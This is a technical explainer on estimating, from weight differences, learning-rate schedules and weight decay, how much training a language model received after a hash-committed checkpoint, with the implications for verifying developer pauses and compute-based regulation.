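# Estimating how much training a model received after a hashed checkpoint

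## What a hashed checkpoint shows and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have from under a billion to more than a trillion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. A developer who wants to prove later which weights existed on a certain day can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint file, and keep the weights themselves secret.

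Suppose a different model from the same developer appears some months later. We call the fingerprinted checkpoint the snapshot and the other model the later model. How much training separates them? The question arises whenever a developer announces a pause in training. It also arises in regulation, because European Union guidelines attach duties to a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

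### Updates, and the kinds of training they make up

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints quickly, divides each training step into three phases. In the forward pass the model makes predictions on a batch of text. The backward pass then computes, for every weight, how a small change would affect the error (the gradient). Finally an algorithm, the optimizer, uses the gradients to change the weights. One such change is an update. Under AdamW, a very common optimizer, the update of a weight matrix $W$ comes to

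$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t\,(\hat{u}_t + \lambda W_t),$$

which is a rearrangement of the identity in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026). Here $\hat{u}_t$ is a direction that AdamW computes from present and past gradients, $\lambda$ is a small constant that pulls weights towards zero, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the whole change.

A checkpoint meant for resuming a run often holds the optimizer's running averages and a step counter as well as the weights. The counter may not show how many steps the model has trained for in total, because developers reset counters for ordinary reasons. For example, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They started from the checkpoint at step 1,907,359 and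 set the counter to zero, following the official recipe.

All of those 1.9 million steps were pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Later training takes several forms. Continued pretraining (often called "mid-training") keeps the same objective but uses fresh or better-selected text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with good answers and computes the error only on the answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss compares how probable the two answers are under the model in training and under a frozen reference copy (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a checking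 program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. RL depends on what the model can already do, because it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, points out.

The settings that Banaei and colleagues list for OLMo 2 1B give a sense of proportion.

| Stage after pretraining | Data per update | Highest learning rate | Updates |
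|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,852 |
| SFT | 128 examples | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13,466 |
| DPO | 128 pairs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,905 |
| RL, each of two stages | 768 responses for every two updates | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,208 |

The learning rate falls about 150-fold from the first row to the last, so an RL update and a mid-training update are very different, even though each counts as one update.

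The training that follows a checkpoint can be small or very large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, a newer model from the same institute, received 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training (SFT, preference training and RL together). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes transplanting the compatible core of the previous model's weights into a new model, then training it on about 12 trillion tokens. Most people would call that a full pretraining run, even though the new model inherited weights from the old one.

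### Training compute

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute: the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $T$ tokens, the rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6NT.$$

The forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters active on each token, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. With a nominal billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, OLMo's mid-training took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a little over one per cent of its pretraining compute. Counting only active parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. In one illustration by Tao and colleagues, a layer has 128 experts and a token uses four.

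The formula for RL is longer because the model generates its own training data. Each update changes the model, so its earlier attempts become outdated and the developer must keep generating new ones. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes this repeated generation as a bottleneck that pretraining and SFT do not have. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the total at about $10N$ per generated token: $2N$ to generate it, $2N$ to evaluate it with a frozen reference model, and $6N$ to train on it. Without a reference model, the total is $8N$.

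That count assumes that the run trains on everything it generates, which many runs don't do. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) separates the two amounts, counting $2N$ FLOP for each token in sampling and $6N$ for each token in an update. The amounts can differ widely. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a model of 8.19 billion parameters with RL on customer-service tasks. The model processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation, but the run's roughly one hundred updates used only 0.108 billion, partly because the method drops any group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Generation took 89 per cent of the run's 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With the same total compute, SFT could have trained the model on about 0.94 billion tokens, nearly nine times as many as this run did.

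Whether to count synthetic data generation in a model's training compute is partly a matter of convention. The EU guidelines count it, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### What the hash proves

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. Publishing a digest therefore commits the developer to one file. When the developer later hands over the snapshot, anyone can hash it again, and a match shows that the developer had that same file when it published the digest.

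The comparison needs the commitment because without it, a developer who had trained for months could present a recent checkpoint as the March snapshot and point to how little had changed since. Once it has committed to a hash, the developer has to produce the March weights or admit that it can't.

The digest does not show how much the weights have changed. Changing one bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the digest, in no useful pattern, and so does training on another ten trillion tokens. Dang (2012), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, gives the purpose of digests as detecting whether a message has changed since someone generated its digest, and comparing digests gives only a yes or no. Estimating the amount of change requires the snapshot itself. Developers can publish commitments with more structure. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a "quasi-geometric" fingerprint that lets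 a verifier link a checkpoint to the record by geometric closeness, which a plain hash does not allow.

Even the yes-or-no result of a hash comparison needs careful interpretation. A match can expose a false label. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used hashes to show that files labelled as different training steps were byte-for-byte identical in one widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B, part of a family of open models whose many public checkpoints researchers use to study how training unfolds. A mismatch proves less, because converting the weights to another file format or a lower numerical precision changes the digest without any training. A careful commitment therefore specifies exactly which numbers the developer hashed and in what form.

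A matching hash also does not prove that no computation took place, because training can use compute without changing the weights. In the OLMo mid-training run, the schedule brought the learning rate to zero slightly early, and it stayed there for the last 11 of the 23,852 updates. By the AdamW formula, those updates did not change the weights, so a hash taken before them would equal a hash taken after. They still processed some 23 million tokens and used about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

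### At least this much, or no more than this much

A verifier has a snapshot's weights, which match a published hash, and the weights of a later model that descends from the snapshot. From these, the verifier must estimate the number of training updates between them, or the FLOP used for those updates.

That statement assumes that the later model was trained from the hashed checkpoint, and that this training happened after the developer committed to the hash. If the later model came from some other checkpoint, there is no training path between the two to measure, so the verifier has to establish descent first. A developer could also commit to an old checkpoint when it already had a further-trained one, then release the second later without doing any training in between. Comparing the weights can help estimate how much training separates two models, but not when that training happened.

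Suppose a developer promises on 1 March to stop training and publishes the hash of its latest checkpoint. In September, an outside researcher finds that the developer's service runs different weights. The developer says it fine-tuned the model for 500 updates as a security fix, which the promise allowed.

If an analysis of the weights establishes a lower bound of 20,000 updates, the company's explanation is false. A lower bound of 300 would be consistent with the explanation, but also with 300,000 updates. To clear the company, an analysis would have to establish an upper bound by showing that no more than about 500 updates took place, which a lower bound can't do however precise it is.

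A lower bound on the number of updates is easier to obtain than an upper bound. Dividing the observed change in the weights by the most that one update can move them gives the least possible number of updates. An upper bound would require a minimum amount that every update must move the weights, but the eleven OLMo updates did not move them at all. Updates can also undo one another, so a long run can end close to where it began. An upper bound therefore has to rest on more than the two files, such as an assumption that the developer used ordinary settings, or records of what it did.

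### Updates, tokens, compute and capability

People who ask "how much training?" may have any of four quantities in mind, and none of them converts into another without further information.

The number of tokens per update depends on the batch size, so update and token counts can give different measures of how much a model was trained. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports training small models to a target loss with different batch sizes. With the smaller batches, several of the runs took 4.3 to 6.6 times as many updates but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens. OLMo's SFT stage made more than half as many updates as its mid-training stage but used at most about 14 per cent as many tokens, even assuming every example was of maximum length. Token counts are also ambiguous for SFT, because the model processes both prompts and answers but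 only the answers contribute to the loss. Tao and colleagues recommend reporting both counts.

Tokens and compute come apart through model size and, in RL, through all the text that the model generates and the updates never use.

Of the four, capability is the most loosely related to the amount of training, though it may well be what a worried government cares about most. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tracks two models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, through the same sequence of post-training stages. Preference training raised the smaller model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational quality, by 12.1 points and the larger one's by 33.5. The alignment stages also made both models refuse many more harmless requests, so more training did not improve them on every measure. Shen and colleagues, who trained small models to solve chess puzzles, found that the score after RL rose roughly in line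 with the logarithm of RL compute over the range they studied, and rose faster in models with longer pretraining. This makes it hard to estimate compute from a gain in score. If ten times the compute adds ten points, misjudging the gain by three points means misjudging the compute by a factor of two, and the verifier would first have to know how fast that particular model's score rises with compute.

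### What a verifier may hold

Papers on audits sort access into levels but don't always define the levels the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and configuration as part of "white-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits that term to weights, activations and architecture, and classes training data, logs and documentation as "outside-the-box". The second scheme is more useful for estimating later training, because an auditor who has the weights is in a very different position from one who has the records.

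A verifier with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, measure the size of the difference and the number of directions it spans, and test whether the later model descends from the snapshot. This evidence supports lower bounds on how much training the model received after the snapshot.

With query access only, the verifier sees the later model's outputs and, if the developer permits, the probability it gives to each token. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside evaluators often get no more than this. Such access can still be enough to show that some training took place. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents into their copy of OLMo's mid-training and then tried to detect them from token probabilities. As one reference for comparison, they used the public checkpoint from which that stage began, which is equivalent to the snapshot here. A single document seen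 once was almost undetectable. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen documents, the test caught 1.3 per cent of the seen ones. Detection worked much better for a collection. With 87 pairs of documents, one of each pair in the training data and the other a close match from outside it, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the training at the 5 per cent significance level. A positive result establishes that the later model trained on that collection after the snapshot. It gives a very weak bound on the total amount of training, since the inserted documents made up 0.135 per cent of the stage's tokens.

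Training records are the third option, and the only one that could plausibly give an upper bound. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines a training transcript as a run's data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. A verifier could use the transcript to work out total compute or the share of steps that were RL. The verifier also has to check that the transcript is genuine, for example by re-running randomly chosen segments between hashed checkpoints, as *SciCheck* (2026) does. This approach requires that the records exist, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) observes that checkpoints already released lack them.

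All of this requires a later model to examine. If the developer in the example had trained through the summer and kept the result on an internal cluster, or deleted it, the September comparison would involve the wrong model and might show no sign of that training. Proposals to close this gap rely on records of what the chips did. Shavit proposes that chips log hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did, lets inspectors verify the entries, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The argument covers only chips that the inspectors know about.

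## Theory: what weight distance implies about the number of updates

The weight delta (the later model's weights minus the snapshot's) gives the straight-line distance between the two models but not the path training took. To convert that distance into a number of updates, the verifier also needs to know how far one update can move a weight and how much successive updates add up or cancel out. For Adam-family optimizers, including AdamW, a short proof gives an upper bound on the size of one update. Most of the difficulty comes from how updates combine, which depends on the run.

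### The most that one update can move a weight

Plain gradient descent (SGD, when it uses random batches) moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so a huge gradient makes a huge step. Adam divides out the size of the gradient. For each weight it keeps two running averages, one of past gradients $g$ and one of their squares:

$$m_t=(1-\beta_1)\sum_{j\ge 0}\beta_1^{\,j}\,g_{t-j},\qquad v_t=(1-\beta_2)\sum_{j\ge 0}\beta_2^{\,j}\,g_{t-j}^{2}.$$

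The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both below one, set how quickly old gradients fade. Adam then moves the weight by $\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (This leaves out a small constant in the denominator, which only shortens the step, and a correction for the first steps of a run, which does not raise the maximum at the settings used here.)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\left(\sum a_jb_j\right)^2\le\sum a_j^2\sum b_j^2$, limits how large that ratio can get. Take $a_j=(\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2})^{j}$ and $b_j=\beta_2^{\,j/2}g_{t-j}$. Their products add up to the sum in $m_t$, and the squares of the $b_j$ add up to the sum in $v_t$. Provided that $\beta_1^2<\beta_2$, the squares of the $a_j$ form a convergent geometric series, and

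$$\frac{|m_t|}{\sqrt{v_t}}\;\le\;B=\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}.$$

No update can move a weight by more than $B$ times the learning rate, whatever the data. At the default settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $B$ is 7.27. With $\beta_2=0.95$, a common choice for language models, it is 1.17. Published proofs often use looser constants. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) uses $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$, which is 10 at the default settings, and *High Probability Convergence of Adam Under Unbounded Gradients and Affine Variance Noise* (2023) uses a constant of about 32.

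A real run cannot sustain steps of 7.27 learning rates, because the gradient would have to grow by a factor of $\beta_2/\beta_1$, about 1.11, on every step. After a hundred such steps it would be some 34,000 times as large as at the start. If the gradient stays constant, Adam moves the weight by exactly one learning rate per step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove an upper bound on the average step. The bound exceeds one learning rate only by terms that shrink with the length of the run and grow with the logarithm of $v_t$. With a constant learning rate, default settings and a $v_t$ that ends ten times as large as it began, the bound over 10,000 steps is about 1.15 learning rates. For long runs, one learning rate per step is therefore close to a proven maximum for the average step.

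Weight decay needs separate treatment, because it moves weights even when the gradient is zero. Over $k$ updates, AdamW multiplies a snapshot weight $w_0$ by $a=\prod_s(1-\eta_s\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, and adds the Adam steps, each of which later decay also shrinks a little. The decay removes a fraction $1-a$ of the original weight, which is at most $\lambda\sum_s\eta_s$. Adding the two effects gives

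$$|w_k-w_0|\;\le\;\bigl(B+\lambda|w_0|\bigr)\sum_{s=1}^{k}\eta_s .$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and a weight of 0.02, decay contributes 0.002 to the bracket, while $B$ is at least one, so a verifier can ignore decay with almost no effect on this bound.

Strictly, then, the weights give a lower bound on the sum of the learning rates over the run. To get a number of steps, the verifier has to divide by the highest learning rate, $\eta_{\max}$:

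$$k\;\ge\;\max_i\frac{|\Delta w_i|}{\eta_{\max}\,\bigl(B+\lambda|w_{0,i}|\bigr)} .$$

The maximum is over all the weights because each one must satisfy the inequality. A verifier who worries that a hand edit or a conversion error produced the largest change can use, say, the thousandth largest instead. The bound also assumes that only optimizer updates changed the weights.

The method's weak point is that the developer chooses $\eta_{\max}$. In the OLMo stages described earlier, the highest learning rate fell from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in mid-training to 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RL. If a weight moves by at most one learning rate per step, a change of 0.002 takes at least 28 steps at the first rate and 4,000 at the second. A developer accused of 4,000 updates could therefore claim that it made 28 large ones. This claim is not always believable, since a high learning rate can wreck a model, and the verifier can ask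 the developer to resume from the snapshot at the claimed rate and show that training remains stable. But ruling the claim out requires evidence from outside the two files. The learning rate may also differ between weight matrices. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes a common recipe that lowers the learning rate in proportion to a layer's width, so the cap needs to be stated for each matrix.

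The choice of optimizer matters less in practice than it could. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that then scored highest on one capability index, and every pretraining optimizer their developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Muon makes the singular values of each matrix's update roughly equal, so for matrices trained with it, the natural bound is on the largest singular value of ΔW rather than on its largest entry. Models trained with Muon still use AdamW for their bias terms, so the bound above applies directly to those terms.

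### One distance, very different step counts

An example model has 7 billion parameters and a typical weight size of 0.02. The later model has a relative displacement of 0.1, so a typical weight has moved by 0.002. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ throughout, and each update used a million tokens. One update therefore takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the $6NT$ rule.

| How the updates combine | Updates | FLOP |
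|---|---|---|
| Every step at the proven maximum, default settings | 28 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| One learning rate per step, always in the same direction | 200 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

The random-walk row assumes that each step contributes $\eta$ in an independent random direction. The squares of the steps then add on average, so the typical displacement after $k$ steps is $\eta\sqrt{k}$, which gives $k=(0.002/10^{-5})^2=40{,}000$. This ignores weight decay, which at a strength of 0.1 would shrink the snapshot's weights by about 4 per cent over that many steps.

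This calculation counts a full learning rate per step, even though Adam's steps under pure noise are much smaller. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) derives a typical size of $\eta\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$ per weight, or $0.23\,\eta$ with $\beta_1=0.9$. But $m_t$ is an average of past gradients, so each gradient contributes to many updates and moves the weight by about $\eta$ in total. Neighbouring updates therefore share most of their gradients, and a verifier who treated the small steps as independent would overestimate the length of the run 19-fold.

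The result also depends heavily on the size of the weights. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* followed a 70-million-parameter model whose typical weight grew from 0.021 at step 250 to 0.087 at step 20,000. At 0.087, the same relative displacement takes 870 steps in a straight line or about 757,000 in a random walk. The FLOP figures in the last column also depend on batch size, and all fall by a factor of ten with 100,000 tokens per update.

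The random-walk calculation works almost perfectly in one setting, evolution strategies, which train a model without gradients. At each step the algorithm tries $N$ random perturbations of the weights, scores the resulting models, and moves the weights by an average of the perturbations that favors those with better scores. Most directions in a large model hardly affect the score, so most of the movement is random. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, derive a squared distance of $\alpha^2 dT/N$ after $T$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d$ the number of weights. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each, with $\alpha=0.00075$ and $N=30$. Solving their formula for $T$ gives the following estimates.

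| True steps | Distance from the starting model | Steps estimated from the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.28 | 102 |
| 200 | 122.76 | 201 |
| 300 | 149.99 | 300 |
| 400 | 173.00 | 399 |

An error of two per cent or less is remarkable, but the calculation used the exact learning rate and population size. The algorithm also has no momentum, and Hoy and colleagues ran it without weight decay or a changing schedule. When they trained the same model on the same tasks with a gradient-based RL method, it reached similar accuracy after its weights had moved about a hundredth as far. The formula would give less than a twentieth of one step for that whole RL run.

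### Diffusion, and the cost of getting the exponent wrong

Gradient training is neither a straight line nor a pure random walk. Physicists describe the range in between by letting the squared distance grow as a power of the number of steps:

$$D^2=A\,k^{c}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=\left(\frac{D^2}{A}\right)^{1/c}.$$

An exponent $c$ of 2 means movement in a straight line, and an exponent of 1 means Brownian motion, the ordinary random walk. Below 1, the steps partly cancel (subdiffusion), and between 1 and 2, they partly reinforce each other (superdiffusion).

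Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five standard image classifiers that had finished training and trained them for ten more passes over the data. Accuracy had converged, yet the weights kept moving. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point followed a power law. The step length turned out to be easy to predict. In their theory the mean squared length of a step is

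$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2=\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{S\,(1-\beta^2)},$$

with batch size $S$, momentum $\beta$, and a factor $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ that combines the noise in the gradients with the curvature of the loss. They measured that factor once, on one run, and the formula then matched the step lengths of runs with other learning rates, batch sizes and momenta. A verifier with the snapshot and some training data could calibrate step length in the same way.

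Predicting the exponent is much harder. It varied with the learning rate, batch size and momentum, and a higher learning rate lowered it. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back toward that minimum. Large steps overshoot it, so later steps undo earlier ones and the net distance grows more slowly. A verifier who assumes that bigger steps always move the model further will misjudge such a run.

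The exponent also changes during a run. Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers with plain SGD and measured displacement within windows of 1,000 steps. Early windows showed superdiffusion over most time lags. After about 21,000 steps, the exponent for a 14-layer network settled at 0.78. With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the early exponent was 2, which corresponds to movement in a straight line.

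For language models, the late exponents are closer to Brownian motion. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) fitted the Pythia checkpoints from steps 120,000 to 130,000 and found exponents of 1.1 for the 410-million-parameter model and between 0.83 and 0.92 for four larger ones. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports agreement with a subdiffusive model in small language and vision models, and in converged language models that continue training on their original data. The

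 last case is close to the verifier's situation, at least when the developer has not changed the data.

Very early in training, the distance can grow more slowly than any power of $k$. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tracked an image classifier during the first, high-learning-rate phase of training and found that the distance from the random starting weights grew as $\log k$. They explain this by modeling the loss as a rough landscape with barriers on every scale. The weights must get past higher barriers to travel further, and the time to pass a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If $D=a\log k$, then $k=e^{D/a}$, so the number of steps grows exponentially with distance. The slope $a$ also varied with the batch size, so a verifier would need to know the batch size too.

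This need not contradict the superdiffusion that Chen and colleagues saw early on, because they measured movement within short windows, whereas Hoffer and colleagues measured total distance from the start. A path that keeps roughly one direction but keeps slowing down would look straight in each window and logarithmic overall.

To see how much the choice of law matters, suppose a verifier resumes training from the snapshot for 1,000 steps, measures how far the weights move, and finds that the later model is ten times as far from the snapshot.

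| Assumed law | Estimated steps | Effect of measuring the distance 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $c=2$ | 10,000 | 10% too many |
| $c=1.1$ (smallest Pythia model) | 66,000 | 19% too many |
| Brownian, $c=1$ | 100,000 | 21% too many |
| $c=0.83$ (1-billion-parameter Pythia) | 257,000 | 26% too many |
| $c=0.78$ (late image classifier) | 366,000 | 28% too many |
| $D=a\log k$ | 10³⁰ | 1,000 times too many |

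The last row is deliberately unrealistic, because under a logarithmic law no real run could move ten times as far as it did in its first 1,000 steps. But if the true count is 22,000, so that $\log k$ is 10, a 10 per cent error in distance still changes the estimate by a factor of 2.7. For the power laws, measurement error is tolerable, and the main problem is not knowing the exponent. The exponents measured in a single family of language models, over the same 10,000 steps, give estimates that differ by a factor of almost four.

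Comparing outputs instead of weights makes this worse. Kishino and colleagues also measured how far Pythia's predictions shifted, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence grew as a power of the number of steps, with exponents of only 0.15 to 0.33. At an exponent of 0.2, a 10 per cent error in the divergence becomes a 61 per cent error in the number of steps.

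All these inversions assume a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a study of generative models, 1,000 late steps at a constant learning rate moved the weights about 80 times as far as 1,000 late steps at a decaying one. A verifier who calibrated a random walk on the first run would estimate that the second took less than one step. To correct for a changing learning rate, the random-walk formula needs $\sum\eta_s^2$ in place of $\eta^2k$. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, that sum is a third of what it would be if the rate stayed at its starting value, so the 40,000 steps in the worked example become 120,000.

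Distance can also stop growing. Kunin and colleagues model the late phase of training as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, like the motion of a particle held by springs and shaken by noise. The correlation between the particle's positions at two times fades as the gap between them grows, so the expected squared distance levels off at twice the variance of the position. Once a run reaches this plateau, another million steps would not increase the expected squared distance. Their networks, however, were still drifting away after ten passes over the training data.

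### Weight decay as a clock

Weight decay offers a different way to measure elapsed training. At every update AdamW multiplies the existing weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ before it adds anything new. Wang and Aitchison point out that this makes the weights an exponential moving average of past updates, with a memory of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The snapshot enters that average as its oldest term, and its share after $k$ steps is

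$$a=\prod_{s=1}^{k}(1-\eta_s\lambda)\;\approx\;\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{s=1}^{k}\eta_s\Bigr).$$

As in radiocarbon dating, the share that remains indicates how much decay has occurred. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that language model developers typically set $\lambda$ to 0.1. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0003, a remaining share of one half implies $\ln 2/(0.0003\times0.1)$, or about 23,000 steps. At a tenth of that learning rate, it implies about 231,000. As with the lower bound, this method measures the sum of the learning rates, so the verifier needs the whole schedule, not just the final learning rate, to convert that sum into a number of steps.

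Weight decay shrinks the snapshot's share of the weights very slowly during fine-tuning. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ used in OLMo's RL stages, and assuming the same decay strength, halving that share would take 14 million updates. The 5,208 updates of one such stage would reduce it by less than 0.03 per cent.

To estimate the share, the verifier projects the later weights onto the snapshot:

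$$\hat a=\frac{\langle W_{\text{later}},\,W_{\text{snapshot}}\rangle}{\|W_{\text{snapshot}}\|^2}.$$

If everything that training added has a random direction relative to the snapshot, $\hat a$ equals $a$ almost exactly, because chance correlations across 7 billion weights are about one part in 100,000.

Kosson and colleagues analyse this favourable case, in which noise dominates the gradients. Two effects compete over the length of a weight vector. Random updates lengthen it, because each one adds its own squared size, and decay shortens it. For a vector $\omega$ of $d$ weights,

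$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega_{t+1}\|^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega_t\|^2+\eta^2 d .$$

The two effects balance when a typical weight has size $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, which is 0.039 for the settings above. After that, the vector's length stays constant but it keeps turning by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$ radians per step, or a tenth of a degree with these settings. They call this state rotational equilibrium. The derivation assumes a random walk, but they report that its predictions held well in experiments on real networks.

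In equilibrium the clock and the distance carry the same information. The later vector consists of a share $a$ of the snapshot plus new material at right angles to it, and both vectors have the same length, so the relative displacement $r$ satisfies

$$r^2=2(1-a),\qquad k=\frac{-\ln(1-r^2/2)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

A relative displacement of $r=0.1$ gives 167 steps at these settings, and $r=1$ gives 23,000. But $r$ can never exceed $\sqrt2$, the relative distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length. Close to that limit the estimate becomes useless, because it rises from 130,000 steps at $r=1.400$ to 270,000 at $r=1.414$.

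The clock is unreliable because real updates are not random with respect to the snapshot. Suppose the data favour a particular value for some weight. Decay pulls the weight below that value, the gradient pushes it back up, and after any number of steps the weight sits about where it was. The old contribution has decayed and an identical new one has replaced it. The projection includes both, so $\hat a$ stays near one and the clock appears to have stopped. If new updates replace only part of what decayed, the clock runs slow. For example, if the snapshot's true share has fallen to 0.5 after 23,000 steps, but new updates have rebuilt another 0.3 in the same direction, the verifier observes 0.8 and concludes that about 7,400 steps took place. Training that deliberately reverses what the snapshot had learned makes the run look longer. The projection alone therefore gives neither a lower nor an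 upper bound on the number of steps.

*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* gives evidence on how common such rebuilding is. It splits the change in squared weight length into decay, "injection" (the squared size of the update) and "alignment" (how far the update points along the existing weights). Early in the 70-million-parameter run, alignment made up 93.1 per cent of the total and injection 4.7 per cent. By the last step, alignment had fallen to 49.9 per cent and decay had risen to 48.6 per cent, so updates along the existing weights were replacing nearly everything that decay removed.

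Some of this alignment comes from momentum and doesn't make the clock less accurate. Successive Adam updates overlap, so each one points along the weight changes that the previous few just made. For a pure random walk with $\beta_1=0.9$, the formulas of Kosson and colleagues imply a ratio of alignment to injection of 18 to one, close to the early measurement of about 20 to one. Momentum doesn't explain the ratio of 33 to one at the end of the run, so the late updates probably did rebuild older weights substantially. How much of what they rebuilt would have been in a snapshot depends on when the developer took the snapshot.

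Kosson and colleagues also suggest that the clock should work best in networks where a normalization layer cancels the overall scale of a weight vector. The gradient is then exactly perpendicular to the current weights. Just after the snapshot, the current weights still match it, so new gradients cannot restore the part of the snapshot that decay removes. This becomes less true as the weights turn away from the snapshot, because the gradients need no longer be perpendicular to it. The developer also chooses the decay coefficient $\lambda$ and can stop the clock entirely by setting it to zero.

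### Why distance alone gives no upper bound

For any distance $D>0$ and any number of updates $k$, some training run of $k$ updates ends within $D$ of the snapshot. The proof reuses the per-step bound. Summed over all $d$ weights, it says that a run moves the model by at most $(B\sqrt d+\lambda\|W_0\|)\sum_s\eta_s$, where $W_0$ stands for the snapshot's weights. The developer picks the constant learning rate

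$$\eta=\frac{D}{k\,\bigl(B\sqrt d+\lambda\|W_0\|\bigr)}$$

and trains on any data it likes. After $k$ updates the sum of the learning rates is $k\eta$, and the total movement cannot exceed $D$. Each update processes a full batch and costs the usual $6N$ FLOP per token. Since $k$ was arbitrary, no formula that takes only the distance can return a maximum number of updates or a maximum amount of compute. OLMo's last 11 mid-training updates, at a learning rate of zero, are the limiting case.

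Training at a vanishing learning rate may teach the model nothing, but it still uses compute, so it matters if a promise or a rule counts compute. If the worry is capability, one can fairly object that nobody would train this way, though RL can improve a model considerably while moving its weights very little. The proof also doesn't depend on tiny steps. A developer could end as close to the snapshot as it wants by training at ordinary rates for half the run, keeping a copy or using the model to generate data, then adding a penalty on distance from the snapshot and training back towards it, lowering the learning rate at the end.

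An upper bound therefore needs assumptions about how the developer trained. A minimum learning rate is the obvious one, but it is not enough, because updates can still cancel. The verifier also has to assume that they combine at least as well as independent random steps do ($c\ge1$), and that the distance has not levelled off under weight decay or the pull of a minimum. With all of that, a typical weight moves by at least about $\eta_{\min}\sqrt k$, which gives

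$$k\;\lesssim\;\left(\frac{\text{typical change in a weight}}{\eta_{\min}}\right)^2 .$$

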